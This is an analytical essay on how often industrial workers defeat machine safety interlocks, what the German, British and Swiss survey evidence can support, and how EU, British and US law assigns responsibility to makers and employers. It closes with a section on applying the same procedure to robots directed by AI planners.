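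Workers had bypassed safeguards in 20 of the 37 activities. In 17 of the 20, the practitioners recorded that people had to remove the safeguard to do the job because no operating mode existed for it. This fits the third step of the flowchart, which emphasizes operating modes. One of the 20 resembled the setter's problem in the robot cell. At the equipment maker, someone teaching a robot had bypassed the function that stopped it when the enclosure opened.

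Workers had bypassed safeguards in 54% of the activities examined, but these activities were not a representative sample. The researchers chose companies that were familiar with the problem and willing to take part. The practitioners then chose machines with bypassed safeguards and concentrated on main activities and those where they expected bypassing. The result depends heavily on these choices. At the paper plant, workers had bypassed a safeguard in all eight activities examined, compared with 12 of 29 at the other three plants. The researchers say that four case studies do not allow general conclusions. Many of the bypassed safeguards were fixed guards, so the 54% figure is not specific to interlocks.

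The tool received a satisfaction score of 82%. Each company answered six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tool was easy to use, and 18 of the 22 clear answers were "yes". Counting the two unclear answers as "no" would lower the score to 75%. Three companies said the tool was useful for preventing bypassing, but they could not yet know whether it worked. The researchers collected their data in about two months and did not return to see whether workers had stopped bypassing the safeguards.

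### Whether removing an incentive reduces defeat

No published before-and-after study appears to show that removing an incentive made workers defeat interlocks less often. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah also found no sign that anyone had tested the IFA matrix or the checklists from DGUV and the Swiss accident insurer Suva. The case for the procedure rests mainly on the reasons workers give for defeating interlocks, and on the plausible assumption that they would stop if those reasons disappeared.

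Research on machine guarding in small American metalworking firms has not isolated the effect of making a safeguard less of a hindrance. *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2016) dealt with missing guards and safety programmes. An earlier trial, summarised in *Planning theory- and evidence-based behavior change interventions*, compared a programme for owners alone with one for owners and employees.

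The nearest evidence concerns a guard without an interlock. In 2007, a modular blade guard for table saws came onto the American market, designed to obstruct cutting less than the traditional guard. In a survey for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, CPSC (2016), 31% of 200 owners said they removed the new guard often or always, and 42% rarely or never. About 80% said certain circumstances required removing it. The respondents were volunteers, and none reported on a saw sold with the old guard, so the survey cannot show whether the redesign helped. It suggests, though, that making a guard less obstructive is not enough if people still have to remove it for some jobs.

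The injury figures conflict. Product Safety Letter quotes a CPSC staff estimate that in 2017 the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws made with the traditional guard. The staff were not sure the guard explained the difference, because owners of the two kinds of saw might differ in age or in how much they used their saws. The National Consumers League, which campaigned for a stricter rule, points to a trend analysis that found no fall in table saw injuries from 2010 to 2018, although a voluntary standard had required the new guard on new saws since 2010. Old saws stay in use for years, so total injuries might fall slowly even if the new guard worked well.

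Consumer Reports cites an estimate that the guard was not in use in 89% of table saw blade injuries in 2017. To judge from this figure whether guards prevent injuries, we would also need to know how often people saw without one. If they made 89% of their cuts with the guard off, the figure would show no benefit. In CPSC's *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019), staff proposed a further injury study and a survey of saw use, which together would have supplied the missing comparison.

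A company with 12 identical robot cells could run a better test. It could record jams, door openings and defeated interlocks at all of them for three months, then shorten the restart at six of the cells and continue recording for a year. If defeated interlocks became less common only at those six, the shorter restart would be the likely reason. Inspections would have to be unannounced and equally frequent at all 12 cells.

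## How often interlocks are still defeated

No country appears to count defeated interlocks. The best-known figures come from two German surveys that asked people who work with machines, most of them safety specialists, to estimate how common defeat is. Both surveys covered safeguards of every kind, so neither gives a rate for interlocks alone.

### The 37% estimate

HVBG, an accident insurers' federation that has since become part of DGUV, published the first study in 2006. Its researchers considered inspecting every firm, but the metalworking insurers alone had about 133,000 members. In 2004 they instead distributed a short questionnaire, mainly at the insurers' training centres, and 940 people filled it in. Only about 65% of the answers came from inspectors or safety specialists and the rest came from other people on the courses, so DGUV's official summary overstates the respondents' expertise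 when it refers to about a thousand safety experts.

On average, respondents estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14.1% of safeguards and temporarily defeated another 22.7%, which together make the 37% that people still quote. In the DGUV report's annex, companies' own safety specialists gave lower estimates than the insurers' inspectors, 32% in total against 38%. This may be because inspectors see worse firms or because specialists think too well of their own.

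The 37% is an estimated share of safeguards, not machines, because the study's questionnaire asked what percentage of safeguards on machines people had defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), an article by three of the study's researchers, applies the figure to protective equipment, and KAN also reads it that way. DGUV's press release on the study instead applied it to "all stationary industrial machines", but the researchers were asking about metalworking firms, not industry as a whole.

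The share of safeguards defeated can differ a lot from the share of machines with at least one defeated safeguard. Suppose a robot cell has an interlocked door, a light curtain and two fixed panels, and the operators defeat only the door's interlock. They have defeated a quarter of the safeguards, but the whole cell counts as a machine with a defeated safeguard. If workers really had defeated 37% of safeguards, the share of machines affected was probably higher.

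### Two hundred defeated machines

In the second part of the study, inspectors used a longer questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard or someone at the firm pointed one out, which produced 202 cases. Because every case began with a defeated safeguard, the sample can show how and why safeguards are defeated, but not how often. DGUV adds that the sample may contain too many defeats that are easy to see and too few that are hidden in software.

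According to the report, about half of these machines had a CE mark. The annex lists 109 of the 202 as marked but has no record for another 51. Among the remaining 151, 72% had the mark, which may explain the phrase "great majority" in the press release. Neither percentage shows whether CE-marked machines are more or less prone to defeat, since nobody recorded how many of the firms' other machines had the mark.

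In 117 cases, the defeated safeguards included an electromechanical position switch, the usual kind on a guard door. Typically someone had put a loose actuator in the switch, bridged it or removed it. This took 12 minutes on average. In 69% of cases, people who had defeated a safeguard for a particular task left it defeated during automatic running. This behaviour is the reason for IFA's rule that the worst task decides.

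The cases also show that the general survey understated defeat during automatic running. Only 15% of the 940 respondents put automatic running among the three situations that most often lead to defeat, but inspectors recorded it in 100 of the 202 cases, about as often as setup. The difference is partly because operators usually clear faults in automatic mode, so the same defeat can be classed as either fault clearing or automatic running.

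### The survey of 2020 to 2022

IFA repeated the exercise with an online survey, this time in all sectors. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in English in February 2024, reports the answers of 839 people. Just under 70% were safety professionals, either employed by a company or advising one from outside.

The respondents estimated that people defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. Temporary defeat means that workers restore the safeguard after the task. The total may be slightly too high, because a machine with one safeguard defeated permanently and another temporarily could count twice.

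Three sectors had more than 100 respondents each. Interlocks were defeated on an estimated 39.6% of machines in wood and metal firms, 23.6% in the energy, textile, electrical and media sector, and 22.4% in raw materials and chemicals.

The survey asked about types of safeguard rather than interlocks specifically. Movable guards, which include interlocked doors, had the worst result, with 45.4% of respondents reporting frequent or permanent defeat, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for protective devices such as light curtains. These are percentages of respondents, not of guards defeated.

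Fault clearance was the task respondents named most often (63.3%), followed by setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In the robot cell, fault clearance means clearing jams, and setup is the setter's work beside the gripper.

More than a fifth of respondents (21.3%) knew of cases where a manufacturer's staff had defeated safeguards at their company, mostly during installation, test runs and commissioning, and only 31.1% could rule it out. Some respondents said that fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with substitute actuators. In 19 of the 202 cases in the 2006 study, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to defeat the safeguard, and in ten the means of doing so came with the machine.

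### What estimates like these can support

The 2004 averages are averages of guesses, and a thousand people can share the same mistaken impression. With about 900 answers, the standard error for permanent defeat is only half a percentage point, but that measures how precisely the average guess is known, not how accurate it is. The guesses also varied widely. For permanent defeat, the standard deviation was 14.5 points around a mean of 14.1. Since nobody can answer less than zero, a spread that wide suggests many low answers and a few very high ones, which would pull the mean above the typical answer. For example, answers of 5%, 5% and 35% average 15%.

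The later survey's respondents also selected themselves, which could bias the result. IFA advertised the survey at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), which blames most defeat on faults in the machine's protective concept, included one invitation. Someone who has just dealt with a taped-down switch is more likely than someone who has never seen one to read such an article and fill in the form. That would raise the estimate. However, most defeats are quick to undo, so safety specialists will miss some of them, which would lower it.

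The overall figure also depends on the mix of companies surveyed. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees put the share of affected machines at 37.1%, against 23.1% in large companies, but made up only 14% of the sample. If they had made up half, the same answers would have given an overall figure of about 31%.

At least one number in the published results must be wrong. DGUV states that 18.6% of respondents found defeating interlocks acceptable or sometimes tolerable, and that all of them came from small firms, but small firms supplied only 14% of respondents. The 18.6% may be the share within small firms, though that contradicts the text.

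Interlock defeat nevertheless seems to be common, since even half the estimated rate would be about one machine in seven. The surveys are also reasonable evidence of which tasks cause trouble, because the answers fit the inspected cases. They cannot support comparisons based on differences of a few percentage points.

Inspectors could get a better measurement without visiting all 133,000 firms. Checking 400 randomly chosen machines unannounced would give a margin of error of about five percentage points, or somewhat more if many of the machines were in the same factories. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, an IFA information sheet on the new survey, Otto (2022) still called the 2006 study the only systematic investigation of the subject.

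### Britain and Switzerland

Hopkinson and Lekka, of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, studied computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools for the British regulator, HSE. According to their report, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeat as the norm. It was common during setting, proving (trying out a new program), swarf removal and deburring (taking rough edges off the workpiece).

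The trade report *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013) describes the usual method, which was to put a dummy key in the mechanical switch. Some people thought the guards were there for the manufacturer's legal protection rather than their own. In *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, Procter (2013) writes that interlocks seemed easier to defeat on older machines and on "semi-CNC" ones, such as manual machines with computer control added later. Procter runs a company that makes guards, but the account matches HSE's.

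This research was a small qualitative study of small and medium-sized firms. It gives no percentage, and HSE warns that it may not apply to CNC users in general. It is useful because operators and their managers described defeating interlocks as ordinary in their own workshops, so the evidence does not depend on outside specialists' guesses. The trial in Quebec did produce a percentage, but its sample was not representative.

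Suva appears to have published no tampering rate for Switzerland. The International Social Security Association (ISSA) reports that enquiries by German and Swiss insurers from 2011 onwards showed tampering to be very widespread. It quotes the German figure of 37%. No country seems to have published a national estimate in 2025 or 2026, so the German survey remains the most recent.

### Managers who know about it

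Half of the respondents in the later German survey (50.7%) said that a superior had known of a defeated safeguard at their company. DGUV compared companies where managers tolerated defeat, at least in some circumstances, with companies where they did not:

| | Managers tolerate defeat | Managers do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Of these, permanently defeated | 10.9 points | 5.7 points |
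| Respondents reporting an accident due to defeat | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as a sign of managers' "huge influence". Otto calls superiors the best protection against defeat until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat.

The influence may well be real, but these figures do not establish it. The survey question was whether a superior had been aware of a defeat, which would also cover a manager who found a loose actuator and had it removed the same day.

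Managers are also more likely to know of a defeat where there are more of them. If two factories have 40 machines each, with 2 defeated in the first and 20 in the second, and managers in both have a one in ten chance of learning about each defeated machine, the chance that they learn of at least one is 19% in the first factory and 88% in the second. The second would probably be classed as "tolerant" even though its managers behave the same way. Accidents strengthen the effect, because an injury is one of the surest ways for a manager to find out about a defeat.

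A third factor could also produce both results. If a machine lacks a setup mode, for example, the manager may put up with defeat to keep production going, and replacing the manager would then achieve little. Company size could be another such factor, since small firms reported both more defeat and more managers who knew of it.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow companies over time and see whether interlocks were defeated less often after management changed its attitude. A single survey in which the same person answers questions about the managers, the machines and the accidents cannot separate them.

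### Accidents

German accident statistics have no code for defeat, so the accident figures are estimates as well. The respondents in 2004 attributed an average of 24.8% of accidents on machines to defeated safeguards, again with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. DGUV's *Checklist* (2019) for buyers and users repeats the figure as a quarter of accidents on stationary machines.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a much lower estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. It attributes this figure to the IFA survey, but the survey's published questions covered only whether an accident had *ever* happened, so the annual figure must depend on other information.

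The two estimates are hard to reconcile. HVBG counted 676,690 non-fatal machine accidents from 1996 to 2000, or about 135,000 a year. A quarter of that is nearly 34,000, more than three times EUROGIP's number. Machine accidents may have become rarer in the two decades between the estimates, but only a very large fall would explain the difference.

The press release on the 2006 study also mentions over 400,000 accidents on stationary machines that were apparently in proper working order. These made up 60% of all accidents on stationary machines. HVBG used this figure, which is not a count of defeats, to argue that defeat deserved a closer look.

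The more direct evidence that defeating interlocks leads to accidents is modest. Accidents had happened on 27 of the 202 machines in the 2006 study and near misses on 13, though the researchers could not attribute all of them to the defeat. In the later survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of an accident caused by defeat at a company they worked for or supervised, and another 27.1% knew of a near miss.

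### Whether defeat has declined

Setting 37% beside 27% suggests that defeat has fallen by a quarter. But the two surveys differ in almost everything that matters:

| | 2004 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what? | Safeguards | Machines |
| Sector | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| Total for wood and metal firms | – | 39.6% |

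For wood and metal firms alone, the later estimate is slightly higher than the old one. This comparison is not quite fair either, because 384 of the 940 questionnaires in 2004 came through the insurer for precision and electrical engineering, whose successor covers the energy, textile, electrical and media sector. Weighting the later figures in the same proportions (41% for that sector, at 23.6%, and 59% for wood and metal, at 39.6%) gives about 33%. That is a drop of four percentage points, which is too little to mean much when individual guesses vary so widely.

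The change of unit suggests a larger decline than the raw figures show. If 37% of safeguards meant, say, 45% of machines in 2004, then 33% of machines would be a real improvement. But respondents may not have taken the wording that literally, and someone estimating from memory may well give the same answer to both questions.

Asked to compare the present with ten years earlier, 57.3% of respondents thought that people defeated interlocks on fewer machines, 24.2% saw no change and 18.5% thought they did so on more. At least 23% had less than ten years' professional experience, so they could not have made the comparison from their own working lives.

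The evidence slightly favours a modest decline in defeat, mainly because more than three times as many respondents saw a decrease as saw an increase. It does not justify saying that defeat has fallen by ten points.

Even an effective procedure would have had little time to affect these figures. If machines last 20 years and firms replace them at a steady rate, only about two in five machines in use in 2021 were newer than the 2013 edition of ISO 14119.

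## Who enforces the provision, and against whom

ISO 14119 gets its force from product law, which applies to the machine's maker, and workplace law, which applies to the company that runs the machine. ISO itself has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. A maker can ignore the standard and still sell a lawful machine if the machine meets the legal requirements another way.

### What EU law requires of the maker

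The main law for makers in the EU is the Machinery Directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006). Its Annex I requires the maker to have the machine's risks assessed and then to design the machine in line with the results. KAN notes that the maker must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and argues that defeat of a safeguard is foreseeable wherever it obstructs the work. The October 2025 draft revision of ISO 12100 (ISO, 2025) defines such misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour".

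The legal rule closest to clause 8 of ISO 14119 is section 1.4.1 of the same annex. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, guards and protective devices must "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". They must also obstruct the view of the process as little as possible and allow essential work, such as changing tools, if possible without anyone removing the guard or disabling the device. A maker who makes the switch harder to defeat but leaves the setter unable to work has therefore dealt with only part of the section.

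The faults of the original robot cell, before its redesign, match the annex unevenly:

| Fault in the original cell | Relevant requirement in Annex I |
|---|---|
| A spare actuator defeats the door switch in a minute | Safeguards must not be easy to bypass (1.4.1) |
| The setter cannot move the robot with the door open | A machine that has to run with a guard open needs a mode with its own protection (1.2.5) |
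| Boxes jam 12 times a shift | The maker must take all necessary steps to prevent accidental blockages, and provide for clearing the rest safely (1.3.7) |
| The program takes 45 seconds to restart | None of these sections sets a time limit |

The slow restart was the operators' strongest everyday incentive to defeat the interlock, but it breaks no specific rule. An authority that objected to it would have to base its case on foreseeable misuse.

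Section 1.2.5 is more exact. When someone selects a mode for work with a guard open, the selector must disable every other mode, allow hazardous movements only while someone keeps a control pressed, limit those movements to reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anyone from setting off a movement by touching a sensor. The last condition matters in the robot cell, where a freed box can trip a sensor and start the robot. If a maker cannot meet all four conditions at once, the selector must activate other measures that make the working area safe.

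### How the standard gives a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer builds a machine to that standard, authorities must presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can rebut this presumption with evidence.

A type-B standard such as ISO 14119 gives a conditional presumption of conformity. For the equivalent British system, the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026) explains that either a type-C standard or the maker's own risk assessment has to show that the solution is adequate for the machine. A riveted, highly coded switch would not meet this condition on a door that the setter has to open while the robot moves.

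The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the 2024 edition of ISO 14119 to the EU's list on 7 September 2026, two years after ISO published it. Europe had adopted the edition in 2025. The decision cites it together with its 2026 amendment and keeps the entry for the 2013 edition. It also cites the 2025 editions of both robot standards and a new type-C standard for palletisers, EN 415-4:2025, which the builder of the robot cell should read before ISO 14119.

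The new edition gives makers the presumption only from the day of its citation, even if they adopted it earlier. In its present form, the presumption will last about four and a half months, because the Directive and its list of standards both end on 20 January 2027.

| Market | Edition that gives the presumption |
|---|---|
| EU, under the Directive | 2013 or 2024, until the Directive ends |
| EU, under the new Regulation | Depends on a separate list, still pending in April 2026 |
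| Great Britain | 2013, as of 8 August 2026 |

A builder who sells the same cell in France and Scotland may have to cite a different edition of ISO 14119 in each country. The builder could still follow the 2024 edition for both and explain to a British inspector how the cell's door meets the law.

### The new Regulation from January 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023) replaces the Directive and applies directly in every member state. Which of the two covers a machine depends on when the maker first supplies that individual machine on the EU market. If the builder delivers one cell in December 2026 and an identical one in February 2027, the first falls under the Directive and the second under the Regulation.

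The Regulation changes little in the law on defeating interlocks. The essential requirements move to Annex III, but the outline in Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) lists the sections on operating modes and guards under their old numbers. Makers still have to consider foreseeable misuse and to design safeguards that are not easy to bypass. The Regulation also adds rules, for instance on machines whose behaviour evolves after sale.

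The standards are less settled. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, report that reviewers had nearly finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the Regulation. The Commission called the first list a priority and expected to attach restrictions to some standards where the requirements are new or updated. The entry for the 2026 amendment to ISO 14119 on the site of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), links it only to the old Directive. A maker who plans to rely on the standard after 20 January should therefore check whether the Official Journal cites it under the Regulation. If it does not, the maker can still use the standard but has to show conformity without the presumption.

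At the same meeting, France objected to the draft revision of ISO 12100, arguing that the Regulation requires physical barriers while the draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. Some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only lawful option. The meeting agreed that the draft needed improvement. The outcome will affect designers who want to remove an incentive to defeat the interlock by replacing a door with something people can walk through.

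### Market surveillance

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses conformity, signs the declaration and applies the CE mark without any outside check. A market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale or already supplied, may be the first independent body to examine the design. These authorities work under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which already covers machinery, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230*.

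Such an authority can demand the maker's documents and require changes. It can also have a machine withdrawn, which stops further supply, or recalled from users. But a member state may not obstruct the sale of machinery that complies with the Regulation, so the authority must show that the design fails a legal requirement. That means showing that the maker made the switch too easy to defeat, or left people no reasonable way to do a foreseeable task. A photograph of a taped switch in one factory is not enough to prove either.

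Surveillance on this scale takes engineers and time. At the April meeting, the European Commission listed three critical weaknesses of the present system: under-resourced authorities, outdated rules, and unfair competition for firms that obey the law. It planned to propose a revision in the third quarter of 2026.

Poor accident data make it harder to choose which machines to examine. Under the Regulation, member states must send the Commission data on accidents and safety defects every five years, for the machine categories on a high-risk list and others that concern them. The Commission can use the data to move a category into the group that always needs assessment by an outside body. One possible ground for doing so is that makers keep applying the relevant standards wrongly and surveillance has not helped. In principle, repeated defeat of interlocks on one kind of machine could lead to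 stricter checks on all its makers.

The contractor analysing the first data told the April meeting that national figures were inconsistent, detail was limited and reporting methods differed. Industry representatives and member states both asked for the root cause of each accident, in particular whether the machine was at fault. Nobody can determine that from an accident record that contains only "hand crushed, guard open".

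Governments can also act against a weak standard. At the same meeting, France challenged the standard for ride-on lawnmowers, using accident data on rollovers. In August 2026 the Department for Business and Trade restricted the presumption for a standard on high-pressure water jet machines because it fell short on four requirements, including ergonomics and the reliability of control systems. A similar objection to a type-C standard that omitted a necessary operating mode would affect every maker who relied on it, which seems more efficient for a small authority than pursuing them one by one.

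### Employers and workers

The EU Regulation largely leaves rules on the use of machines to the member states, as long as those rules do not allow modifications that conflict with it. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a factory that assembled its own robot cell would have the duties of both a manufacturer and a user.

In Germany, the Occupational Health and Safety Act and the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health make the company using the machine responsible for its safe operation, according to DGUV. Section 15(2) of the Act, which KAN cites, also requires workers to use machines and protective devices as intended. KAN adds that the maker must not rely on the operating company to enforce this duty. State inspectors and the accident insurers' inspectors both visit workplaces.

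In Italy, the employer's duty begins with choosing a suitable machine and includes preventing its use for unsuitable jobs, according to Di Donato and colleagues. They consider it essential to assess whether the safety devices on older machines without a CE mark are still effective. Workers may not remove or alter a safety device without authorisation.

In Britain, the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 apply to employers. Regulation 11 requires guards that people cannot easily bypass or disable and that do not unduly restrict a necessary view of the machine, which is close to the EU Directive's wording for makers. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires designers, manufacturers and suppliers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that equipment is safe to set, use, clean and maintain. Section 8 prohibits anyone from intentionally or recklessly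 interfering with safety equipment. HSE inspects many of the workplaces and also oversees the makers of machines for use at work, so an inspector who finds a defeated interlock can refer its design to colleagues.

In the United States, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces duties on employers. It has no general power over companies that make industrial machines, and it cannot fine workers, although they must follow safety rules. Its machine guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect people from hazards such as moving parts. Its lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires employers to isolate a machine from its energy sources during servicing. Small routine jobs in normal production are exempt from lockout if another measure protects the worker effectively.

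The exemption is important for jam clearing. If the door interlock works, an American employer could argue that an operator who straightens a box has effective protection without a full lockout. If someone has put a spare actuator in the switch, that argument fails, and the employer may have broken both rules. In 2025 OSHA's maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

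### The same injury in two robot cells

Suppose a setter in the original robot cell puts a spare actuator in the door switch to teach the robot a new stacking pattern, and the gripper breaks the setter's wrist. The next day, an inspector finds the actuator still in place.

The evidence against the employer is on site. The inspector can photograph the switch, ask the supervisor who knew about it, and check whether the company had trained the setter or ever inspected the door.

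To act against the builder, an authority would have to show that nobody could set up the robot with the interlock working, that this was already so on delivery, and that the builder should have foreseen the result. All three are true of the original cell, and DGUV holds the manufacturer responsible for the lack of a suitable setup mode.

Suppose the same injury happens in the redesigned cell because the setter found the slow setup mode tedious and defeated the interlock. The case against the builder would be weak, because the builder can produce a record of the incentive, the mode that dealt with it, a trial with a setter and the measures that made defeat harder. The employer would still have to explain how the setter defeated the interlock and why nobody noticed.

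According to DGUV, the operating company is initially responsible for running a machine with ineffective safeguards, but the maker can also be liable for an unsuitable safety concept, especially if it gave too little thought to foreseeable misuse. Di Donato and colleagues agree that a maker answers for design choices that encourage people to use a machine contrary to its instructions. They also warn that the line between plain misuse and reasonably foreseeable misuse is widely disputed, which could help a maker defend itself against a claim.

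### Why penalties probably fall on employers

Most official penalties for defeated interlocks probably go to employers, and most probably follow an injury. OSHA's fines go to employers by law. For Europe, the claim about employers is an inference from how the two kinds of enforcement work.

The design evidence is older and harder to get. Under the Machinery Directive, the maker has to compile a technical file that includes the risk assessment and keep it for at least ten years after manufacture. Many machines stay in use for longer. If a cell built in 2014 injures someone in 2026, the maker may have lawfully thrown away the only document that shows whether anyone considered how the setter would work. The buyer normally receives the instructions and the declaration of conformity, but not the file.

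A surviving file may also contain little about incentives, since Annex G is optional. A maker can write "defeat considered, coded switch fitted" and claim to have followed the standard. To challenge that sentence, an inspector would have to reconstruct the work task by task, years later, perhaps on a machine the customer has since altered.

Injuries bring inspectors to the machine. In Britain and the United States, an employer can commit an offence or violation before anyone is hurt, and inspectors can order changes on a routine visit. But a worker who hears that an inspector is at reception can hide a defeated interlock by pocketing the actuator used to bypass it. After a serious accident, the machine is more likely to remain as it was when the accident happened.

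None of this evidence is a count of enforcement actions. A proper test would sort fines, prosecutions and formal notices by whether they went to an employer or a manufacturer, and by whether an injury came first. Press releases would be a poor substitute, because a regulator is more likely to publicise a serious injury than a warning issued where no one was hurt. They would also miss cases where a manufacturer quietly changed a design after a call from the authority.

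### Civil claims, insurers and buyers

Makers can face civil liability as well as fines. DGUV reads section 823(1) of the German Civil Code as requiring makers to monitor their products after sale. They must look for misuse involving defeated safeguards and use the findings in later designs. If a builder's technicians reported spare actuators in five robot cells and the builder then sold a sixth with the same door, it would have a weak position in court.

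Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will make EU law on civil claims more demanding for products that makers place on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose it, or if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The maker can rebut either presumption. For new machines, a missing record of how the designer dealt with defeat could thus hurt the maker more than the claimant.

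American workers have a particular reason to sue the maker, because workers' compensation laws generally bar them from suing their own employer. Such suits can be hard to win, as a well-known New York case, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), shows. A plastics company cut a hole in the safety gate of its moulding machine so that it could mould beads onto a continuous cord, which the closed gate did not allow. A young operator's hand went through the hole and into the mould. The state's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable, because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. The court said that a maker has no duty to design safety features that nobody can circumvent.

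The gate's interlock still worked, and the employer had a production reason to get round it, so this was close to the situation clause 8 addresses. Under the flowchart, a designer who knew about the beads would have had to look for a gate that let the cord through. The court asked the narrower question of who had changed the machine. Other American courts, including New Jersey's, give more weight to whether the maker could have foreseen the change, and might decide the same case differently.

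Germany's accident insurers combine several of these roles. Their inspectors can order an employer to restore a safeguard before an accident happens. When someone is hurt, the insurer pays for treatment and pensions, and can recover its costs from an employer who was grossly negligent. It can also take over the injured worker's claim against a third party, such as the machine's maker. An insurer that pays for many similar injuries has the records to notice a bad design and a financial reason to act on it.

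Civil claims and cost recovery still start with an injury, but a purchase contract can be enforced before anyone is hurt. If the contract for the robot cell requires that a setter be able to teach the robot without defeating the door interlock, delivering a cell that fails this requirement is a breach, and the customer does not have to prove what the builder foresaw. Small firms, where defeat appears to be most common, may lack the bargaining power to insist on such a term.

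## Applying the procedure to people who work with AI-directed robots

The robot in the palletising cell follows a fixed program, and a setter teaches it each new position. In an AI-directed robot, an AI model called the planner decides what to do next, often from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the damaged boxes on the left-hand pallet".

Figure AI, a Californian company, introduced a model of this kind for its humanoid robots in February 2025. That year, its robots loaded sheet metal for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit, which does a narrower range of jobs, has moved plastic totes in a Georgia warehouse since 2024.

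Suppose the customer adds a planner to the redesigned robot cell so that the robot can stack boxes of mixed sizes.

### The same door

The fence, the door and the interlock stay the same. Opening the door still has to stop the robot, the operator still loses 15 seconds by using the door, and a worker would still need about half an hour to get past the rivets. The two yes-or-no questions in the IFA matrix and its list of benefits also apply unchanged.

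The October 2025 draft of ISO 12100 gives five examples of what can create an incentive to defeat a safeguard. The safeguard may slow production or interfere with something else, be hard to use, affect people other than the operator, prevent a task, or not seem suitable to the people who work with it. None of these depends on what directs the robot, though a planner could make the last one more common. An operator who has watched the robot steer round fallen boxes for months may come to believe that it would also steer round a person, and see no point in the guard door. The IFA matrix has no column for that belief, because its columns list the benefits of defeating a safeguard.

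According to IBF Solutions, robots with limited power and force can usually work without a fence, because ISO 10218-2 limits the pressure and force they may exert on a person's body. With no door to defeat, workers may be tempted to raise the robot's speed or force settings instead. ISO 14119 does not cover this case, but ISO 13849-1 does, through requirements on motivation that Fortress Safety says were introduced in the 2023 edition. A designer could still use the rows of the IFA matrix to ask what the worker would gain without the speed limit.

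### People's tasks and the robot's tasks

The rating method depends on a complete list of tasks. A builder can compile one for a robot with a fixed program, but not for a robot directed by an AI planner, because operators can give it new tasks at any time, such as removing the top layer of boxes and turning the labels outwards.

The rows of the matrix are for people's tasks, so the difficulty is smaller than it looks. The draft of ISO 12100 defines a task as an activity that one or more persons perform on or near the machine. A planner may accept thousands of instructions, but people enter a cell for far fewer reasons. The request to turn the labels adds no row if the robot does it by itself. It adds one only if somebody has to go in, perhaps to show the robot which side the label is on.

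ISO's draft requires the designer to consider at least 15 tasks. They include teaching, recovery from a jam, restarting after an unscheduled stop, and both preventive and corrective maintenance, several of which have no row of their own in the IFA matrix. For a cell with a planner, three reasons for going in deserve particular attention:

- **Resetting objects.** The robot drops a box where it cannot reach it, or leaves the stack crooked.
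- **Demonstrating a movement.** Some planners learn from a person who guides the arm or steers it remotely.
- **Recovering from a failure.** The planner stops because it cannot find a way to continue.

Whether people enter more often overall depends on the planner and the work. A good planner may free a twisted box that would have stopped a fixed program. But customers buy planners to handle varied goods, and varied goods can go wrong in more ways. The builder can find out by letting the operators give their own instructions for a few trial shifts and recording why anyone opens the door.

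Demonstration could be the most troublesome of the three. In the cell's setup mode, the setter moves the robot slowly with buttons. If the planner can learn a new grip only when someone guides the gripper by hand, nobody can demonstrate one in that mode, and the rating for the whole door goes back to "high". The builder could add hand-guided control, one of the types of collaboration in ISO 10218-2, or let the operator demonstrate the grip remotely from outside the fence.

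A planner also offers some new ways to remove an incentive to defeat an interlock. An operator outside the fence could tell the robot to push a fallen box aside and carry on. The draft of ISO 12100 recommends building diagnostic systems into the control system so that nobody has to disable a safeguard to find a fault. In this cell, a screen beside the door could show the camera image and the object the planner failed to recognise.

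Another approach is to close the list by allowing the planner to accept only certain kinds of job. The EU's new machinery Regulation sets a similar limit, requiring that control systems with self-evolving behaviour do not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A planner that changes only when its supplier updates it may not count as self-evolving, but the limit seems sensible for it too. However, if the permitted list is too short, operators will reword their requests until the planner accepts them, or go in and do the job by hand.

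### ISO 10218 on tasks, modes and defeat

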